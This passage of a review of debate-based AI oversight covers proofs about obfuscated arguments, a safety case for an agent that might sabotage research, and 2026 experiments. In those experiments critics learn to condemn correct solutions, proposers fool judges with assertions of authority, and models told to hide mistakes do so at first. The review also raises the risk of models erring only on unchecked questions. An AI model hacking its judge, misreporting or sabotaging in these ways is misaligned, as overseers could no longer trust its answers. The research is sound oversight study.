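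Someone suggested in reply that the paper should still change many people's minds, because they may not have realized that the only problem was getting true arguments accepted. That seems fair, but while the proof shows that an obfuscated argument need not be a winning strategy, it leaves open whether many useful truths have stable arguments.

The same reader found the title misleading because "avoiding" obfuscation suggests a complete solution, and believed the title would change in the next version. The July 2026 version keeps it, though its abstract uses the weaker word "mitigate."

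Another reader objected that stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate. The reply was that stability should be considered together with the argument's size, because what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about who is lying.

A third asked what happens if people always find negative-sounding claims improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to exploit this bias. Bob would then have to disagree with the judge or contradict his own earlier estimates, and he would lose either way. The reply acknowledged that systematic bias is a big issue. Even a process that examined every branch of the argument could give wrong answers if the people judging them were biased, so a faster version could too.

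### A random check by the second debater

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies Bob's job further. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true, but Bob doesn't have to judge whether any of them is. If her argument is less stable than the rules allow, he shows this and wins. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

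Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when most do not. She must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from those she called supportive, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a misreported one. If she had instead said that 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, Bob would have won by pointing out that one false report could decide the outcome. Her argument about RSA-2048 would lose for the same reason.

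To catch a lie, Bob has to pick a false subclaim at every level. With three levels and a ρ of 4, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. About 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If each claim had 99 subclaims, there would be 99³, or 970,299, claims to check at the bottom level.

The guarantee holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate protects against lies only on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy here whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier.

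If the judge makes no mistakes, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied. But real judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of true claims at the bottom level, an honest Alice would lose about ten of the 190 debates. A lie with the minimum 1-in-64 chance of discovery would be caught only about three times, so a few losses would no longer be good evidence that Alice had lied.

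Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment can be consulted only by asking questions, as is usually assumed. If the best available argument has stability ρ at each of d levels, Bob and the judge together need about ρ^d answers, including Bob's predictions of what a person would say. They conclude that further progress requires a different assumption about human judgment.

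Bob's role is now so mechanical that the debate may not need him. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to a verifier. According to Li and colleagues, these work if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The protocols also require the whole computation to be fixed in advance, whereas Alice can choose subclaims as a debate proceeds.

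### How much of a debate the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by "debate query complexity". This is the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no entries) that a judge must read from the question and the debate to be sure of deciding correctly.

Suppose a computation has about a million elementary steps. Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob gives the location of a step she got wrong. The judge reads the location, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and then reads three more bits to check that step. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit to what the judge reads.

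The paper proves that this logarithmic growth applies to essentially everything debate can settle in principle. Alice can write out the judge's reasoning about a longer debate and let Bob point to an error in it. The paper also proves that judges can't do much better. A judge who reads 20 bits, using the earlier ones to choose the next, can reach only about a million places in the material, so the judge needs about 20 reads if the answer could depend on any of a million bits.

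These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error and obfuscated arguments never arise. It is an open question whether the judge's work stays this small with realistic debaters. The measure also counts only the bits the judge reads, not how hard they are to understand, so twenty bits could include one judgment that takes an expert all day.

### What a safety case would have to assume

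Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an isolated datacentre for about 12 hours at a time and returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

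Debate training can at best limit how often the agent is wrong, so the sketch also assumes a low-stakes setting, where a few bad answers can't cause serious harm. The developers keep training the agent by debate while they use it, to stop its error rate from rising.

To argue that the agent's answers are mostly true, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has people, or a model imitating them, judge every branch. Running this process would take far too much work, so the developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers, and that the process gives true answers even when its inputs are slightly wrong. The second requirement includes stability, but Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box for stability blank because they don't yet know how to support it.

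They also doubt that every truth, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is promising, can be broken into subclaims. Some false claims may be too easy to defend, because a debater can change the meaning of a word between subclaims and the judge sees only the last subclaim. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues introduced to prevent this trick.

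If a question has no stable argument, the system gives no answer. Buhl and colleagues consider this safe, but the method would be of little use if it often failed to answer. They also lack a reliable way to show that debaters aren't holding back winning strategies during training, and they say their sketch can't yet support a strong case for alignment.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in other safety-critical industries, where a safety case addresses hazards throughout a system's life. The paper finds that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system only after developers have built it.

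### Testing the protocols on language models

The papers on prover-estimator debate, query complexity and Li and colleagues' protocol contain proofs but no experiments with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the central empirical question is how to use their ideas in training, and they expect that experiments may need looser rules than the theorem requires.

One proposal is to give the two debaters different jobs. Alice defends a solution, while Bob looks for flaws and estimates how plausible the evidence is. His estimates could come from sampling a model's answer several times or from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. The developer would update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has caught up with her latest strategy.

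The reader who doubted the theorem's importance wanted experiments that use well-informed, well-trained human judges and aim for correct verdicts almost every time, not just a statistically significant improvement over a baseline. A reply agreed that later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments and called for datasets designed to reveal them.

In one proposed test, debaters argue over whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another, and only they can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can present a different but valid proof, so checking its logic won't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

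## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Prover-estimator debate and its successors exist so far only as proofs. But researchers have begun to train language models in simpler debates. These experiments are the best test of the fourth premise, that training on the judge's verdicts produces true answers rather than ways to trick the judge. Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater on verdicts in 2024, but they told it which answer to defend, so training could improve its arguments but not its answers. In three experiments from 2026, the models wrote their own answers and researchers measured proposer accuracy.

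### A proposer and a critic

All three experiments use the same basic game. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. The proposer wins if the judge accepts the solution, and otherwise the critic wins. The same model usually plays both proposer and critic.

Only the proposer can choose the true side. When the proposal is right, the critic is on the false side and can win only if the judge makes a mistake. If the proposer is right 70% of the time, the critic can honestly win at most 30% of debates. If the proposer improves to 95%, that limit falls to 5%. As the proposer improves, more of the critic's reward has to come from misleading the judge. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, neither debater is assigned to lie.

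In this game, the truth advantage is the share of correct proposals that the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect proposals it accepts. Researchers measure the critic's contribution by comparing debate with the same training without a critic, where the judge reads only the solution. They also train a model directly on the true answers, which should give roughly the best result any judge could produce.

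### Better answers from a worse judge

The smallest of the three experiments used copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, as debaters and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. Each training step used 64 problems with eight debates on each, and the researchers estimated that 100 steps cost about $250.

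Debate took two forms. In the shorter form, the critic spoke once. In the longer form, the proposer replied to the critic, who then had the last word. Proposer accuracy rose in every condition. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training on the true answers. With Qwen itself as judge, the conditions were hard to tell apart, which makes sense because Qwen could recognize correct solutions almost perfectly before training began.

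Meanwhile, in the longer debates, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, whether or not it had found an error. The same thing happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly.

The researchers blame the debate's rules, under which the critic gains nothing by admitting that a solution is good and the proposer can't answer the critic's final speech. They suggest penalizing the critic when the proposer shows that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

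The accuracy result is weak evidence for debate. It comes from one random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for training without a critic. They also didn't compare against an untrained critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit.

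### Why a judge who is usually wrong can still teach

The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected more and more of its correct answers. This can happen if correct answers are still more likely to win than incorrect ones. For example, a hypothetical judge that accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones would reject four out of five correct answers, but a correct answer would still be four times as likely to win as an incorrect one.

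Reinforcement learning of this kind compares several attempts at the same problem. If four of eight attempts are correct, the average chance of winning is 12.5%. Correct attempts have a 20% chance on average and incorrect ones 5%, so training makes correct answers more likely. A critic that is equally harsh on every answer lowers all the rewards without changing which answers get higher rewards.

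The judge's accuracy can even fall because the proposer is improving. The judge in this table always accepts 20% of correct proposals and 5% of incorrect ones:

| Proposer accuracy | Calculation | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 × 20% + 0.50 × 95% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 95% | 35% |
| 95% | 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 95% | 24% |

This judge is good at rejecting wrong solutions but bad at recognizing right ones, so its accuracy falls when a better proposer gives it more right ones. That can't explain the whole decline in the Qwen experiment, because the judge also rejected a growing share of the correct solutions. Still, a fall in the judge's accuracy doesn't by itself mean that lying has become advantageous.

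Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the general rule. They call the difference between the two acceptance rates J, which is the same quantity as the truth advantage here. In the example, J is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. If p is the probability that the model gets a problem wrong, then during training it changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η depends on the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is negative, they take over, and when it is zero the model learns nothing. A small J makes learning slower but, in this theory, doesn't change where it ends up. Rad and colleagues tested the rule by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python programs, and its accuracy did switch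 from rising to falling at about J = 0.

### When the signal fails

The critic is rewarded for pushing the judge's acceptance rates for both correct and incorrect solutions towards zero. If it got them down to 2% and 0.5%, a correct solution would still be four times as likely to be accepted as an incorrect one. But if half the solutions were correct, the judge would reject all eight attempts at a problem about 90% of the time, and the proposer would learn nothing from those problems. At 20% and 5%, the judge would reject all eight only about a third of the time. If the critic's tricks worked better against correct solutions than against incorrect ones, J could become negative.

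The proposer can also change the rates. The 5% in the example is an average over the mistakes the proposer makes now. Suppose one rare kind of wrong answer wins 60% of the time. It hardly affects the average while it is rare, but it earns three times as much as a correct answer, so training will make it common. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may drift in this way, and that J gives only the direction of learning at a particular moment. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, distinguishes random errors from errors that follow the model's own mistakes. It recommends measuring error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

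J can be positive on average but negative on some problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on programming tasks whose tests were too lenient. As the theory predicts, incorrect programs did not become more common overall. But close to half of the mistakenly awarded reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on particular tasks.

The theory also assumes that the model sometimes finds the correct answer, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. *Checking the Checkers* points out that with this penalty, a small J can leave the model permanently less accurate than it would have been with reliable rewards.

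### Selecting the strongest proposals and criticisms

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the critic's contribution without training any models. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean). The team chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly less than 60% of the time.

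For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions. The critic wrote 50 criticisms of each solution, and the proposer wrote 20 rebuttals to each criticism. This took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost about $500 per question. The judge scored each debate by estimating the probability that the solution was correct. From these scores, the team could calculate what would happen if the proposer picked the best of any number of solutions, or the critic the most damaging of any number of criticisms.

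Without a critic, choosing the solution the judge scored highest out of 20 raised the proposer's accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the same method raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, because the judge gave its highest scores to wrong solutions.

Adding a critic removed this effect on the programming problems and reduced it on the Lean proofs. Optimizing the critic, by choosing the most damaging of ten criticisms, made no measurable difference to proposer accuracy. Here is one way that could happen, with invented scores for two solutions:

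| Solution | No critic | Ordinary criticism | Strongest criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Without a critic, the proposer would pick the incorrect solution. An ordinary criticism is enough to make it pick the correct one, so a stronger criticism would not change its choice.

A follow-up analysis suggests another reason. Extra criticisms can help because the critic can pick the strongest one, or because averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary criticisms reduces noise. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the strongest criticism had little effect except on programming problems where the proposer could also reply.

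Individual programming problems did show effects in both directions. On five of the ten, a stronger critic helped because it was more likely to find an input on which the program failed. On another, no critic could find such an input, and selecting the most damaging criticism lowered accuracy. This resembles the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

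In one published example, the judge reached the right verdict because of a wrong calculation that it had evidently not checked. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average length of a random walk. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct after a weak criticism. This fell to zero when the critic argued that the formula gives 6 in a simple case where the answer should be 4. The formula is wrong, but the correct answer in that case is 5. The walker starts in the middle of a line of three points and has to visit both ends, which takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other.

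Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. Debate also did better than giving the proposer the same number of extra tokens for thinking on the first two, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

Optimizing the critic may have a benefit that these experiments could not detect. The estimates become noisier as selection gets stricter, and accuracy on some tasks was already close to its ceiling. Arcadia Alignment suggests that an optimized critic might matter only on harder questions, or once the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary critic. Best-of-N also works on each question separately, so unlike training, it can't discover a trick on one question and then use it on all the others.

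### Training with Gemini

The strongest evidence comes from a Google DeepMind experiment published by Kenton and colleagues in August 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was supervising a model better at the task than itself.

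The proposer and critic could reason privately before they spoke. The critic's speeches were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. The judge did not change during training.

### A score that falls in both directions

A judge can fail by accepting too much, if the proposer has learned to fool it, or by rejecting too much, if the critic has. Kenton and colleagues wanted one measure that would reveal both failures, and chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It starts with four counts:

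- TP, correct solutions that the judge accepts
- FN, correct solutions that it rejects
- FP, incorrect solutions that it accepts
- TN, incorrect solutions that it rejects

The coefficient is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts carry no information, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The table shows three invented judges, each with 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions:

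| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 97 | 90 | 0.14 |
| Fooled by the critic | 20 | 5 | 0.23 |

For the last judge, which is the one from the earlier example, the MCC is (20 × 95 − 5 × 80) / √(25 × 100 × 100 × 175) = 1,500 / 6,614 = 0.23, which is low but positive. The MCC is positive exactly when the judge accepts a larger share of correct solutions than of incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues count any fall in the MCC during training as reward hacking, so training can meet their definition even if the judge still favors correct solutions.

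### Accuracy with and without a critic

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Compared with training without a critic, debate raised peak accuracy by 2.11 percentage points, while training on the true answers raised it by 4.67. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference, though this is only about two more correct answers in every hundred.

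The difference after the peak is probably more important. Kenton and colleagues located each peak by checking the true answers. A developer working on questions without known answers couldn't tell when to stop and would probably go past the peak, which reduces accuracy only slightly with debate.

The comparison rests on only four runs with a critic, three without and one with the true answers. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but says this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. Debate also used a learning rate four times lower, and half of each batch went to training the critic. Some of the stability could come from this gentler training. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show what slower training would have done by itself.

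The models' outputs do suggest that the critic made a difference. Without one, the proposer came to rely on assertions of authority and remarks meant to influence the judge. One such trick appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In one example, the proposer had to count the orders in which a secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch, given that letters are stacked in the in-box. It wrongly assumed that the last letter was always still to come and would be typed first, and the judge accepted its answer of 128, although the correct answer is 704.

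With a critic, the proposer did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts. In one debate, it had to find the smallest value of an expression and based its answer on a boundary value that no real numbers can reach. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge checked the algebra and agreed. In another debate, the critic made up an objection to a correct solution, and the judge rejected it.

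The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did so, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. A critic with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

Kenton and colleagues also matched proposers with critics from slightly different points in training. Both improved at first, then levelled off after about 40% of the run. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that the 2018 proposal warned about.

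### Word limits

The critic behaved this well only with a word limit. In early runs without one, it dominated by exploiting the judge's preference for long speeches, which led Kenton and colleagues to regard judge hacking as the probable default. Training went similarly well with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

A word limit has a drawback, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain. It also addresses a weakness that researchers already knew about. They could see that the critic was winning too often because they knew how many of the solutions were correct. If a judge had a bias that nobody had identified, researchers would have no obvious rule to add.

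Other changes to the rules didn't help. Having the judge choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than having it assess one at a time. When the proposer had to set out its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### A weaker judge and an extra reply

In a further experiment, the judge could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Its MCC fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the proposer could also reply to the critic. Proposer accuracy followed the same order. The reply did not help the normal judge, but with it, the weakened judge produced nearly the same proposer accuracy as the normal judge did with a critic alone.

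This is the best evidence from training that a longer exchange can make up for a weaker judge. However, the debates fell short of what the designers had hoped for, because the critic often bluffed and invented errors, and the proposer answered with more aggressive rhetoric. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the proposer's reply.

Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to give wrong answers and hide its mistakes. It did so at first, but training on verdicts gradually overrode the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as it did without the instruction. Apparently, solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors that the judge believed throughout training, yet the proposer's accuracy improved about as much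 as it did with an ordinary critic. In the Qwen experiment, too, the proposer improved even though the critic was dishonest.

These instructions are a mild test, because a model that learned to deceive in earlier training might not stop as easily as one that deceives because of a sentence in its instructions.

### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

In the main runs, the critic's reward stopped rising fairly early. To find out whether the critic could have done better, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using a reward based on the true answers. A fixed model produced the solutions.

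One critic earned reward for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another earned reward for convincing the judge of the true verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack incorrect ones. It improved slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge too hard to persuade.

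The two rewards measure different things, so the learning curves are not directly comparable, but the result is relevant to the third premise, that an honest debater can find a flaw and show it to the judge. The model could recognize wrong solutions. Convincing a weaker judge that they were wrong was a separate skill, which the model learned only slowly, even when training rewarded only true verdicts.

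Tricks that exploit a judge's mistakes seem to be easier to learn than mathematical skills. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on the true answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. The model trained on the judge's verdicts had a smaller gap between its rewards on old and new problems. Their explanation is that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skills apply to fewer. If so, training on a few problems where a trick works could be enough to teach a model to use it everywhere.

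### Why the experiments disagree about judge hacking

| Experiment | Proposer accuracy, compared with no critic | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen debaters, Llama judge | Higher, in one run | Rejected more and more correct solutions |
| Arcadia Alignment | Generally higher | Critic reduced overfitting; optimizing it changed little |
| Kenton and colleagues | About 2 points higher at the peak | Stable for much longer, with word limits |

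Debate training made the judge much worse in the Qwen experiment but kept it reliable in the Google DeepMind experiment. Kenton and colleagues point to their harder problems and more capable models to explain the difference. When a proposer already solves most problems, the critic has few real errors to find, so it has more to gain from misleading the judge.

The judges also differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reasoned through each solution and voted eight times. When Kenton and colleagues removed its ability to reason, the critic swayed it easily, much as the Qwen critic had swayed Llama. The critics in both experiments stopped conceding and attacked correct solutions, so the larger difference may have been how well the judge resisted. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models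 Do Not* calls preventing judge hacking an open challenge, and nobody has yet tried training against the mixed juries it proposes.

Findings also differ on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic was enough. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, a critic that stayed fixed throughout training did no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. These results may be compatible, because a proposer can learn over a long training run what gets past a fixed critic, but one that only chooses the best of 20 solutions has no chance to learn this.

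### Tasks whose answers can be checked

All three experiments used tasks with answers that a program can check. Such tasks were needed to measure proposer accuracy, but they may also favour debate, because a critic can usually point to a specific mathematical error. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when a question is subjective or has no clear answer.

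The mathematics experiment may have been harder than necessary because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. Even if the critic showed that a step was wrong, the answer could still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem itself to find out. A judge that assessed the reasoning would need to check only the disputed step.

The work that developers most want to supervise through debate has no answer key. Kenton and colleagues note that passing the tests is not enough even for a coding agent, because the code should also be easy to maintain. On such tasks, a developer could not calculate J or the MCC, or see that accuracy had started to fall. The developer could mix in some questions with known answers and measure the judge on those. But the proposer might learn to make certain mistakes only on questions without known answers,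 and the measurements would then look fine while the rest of its work got worse.
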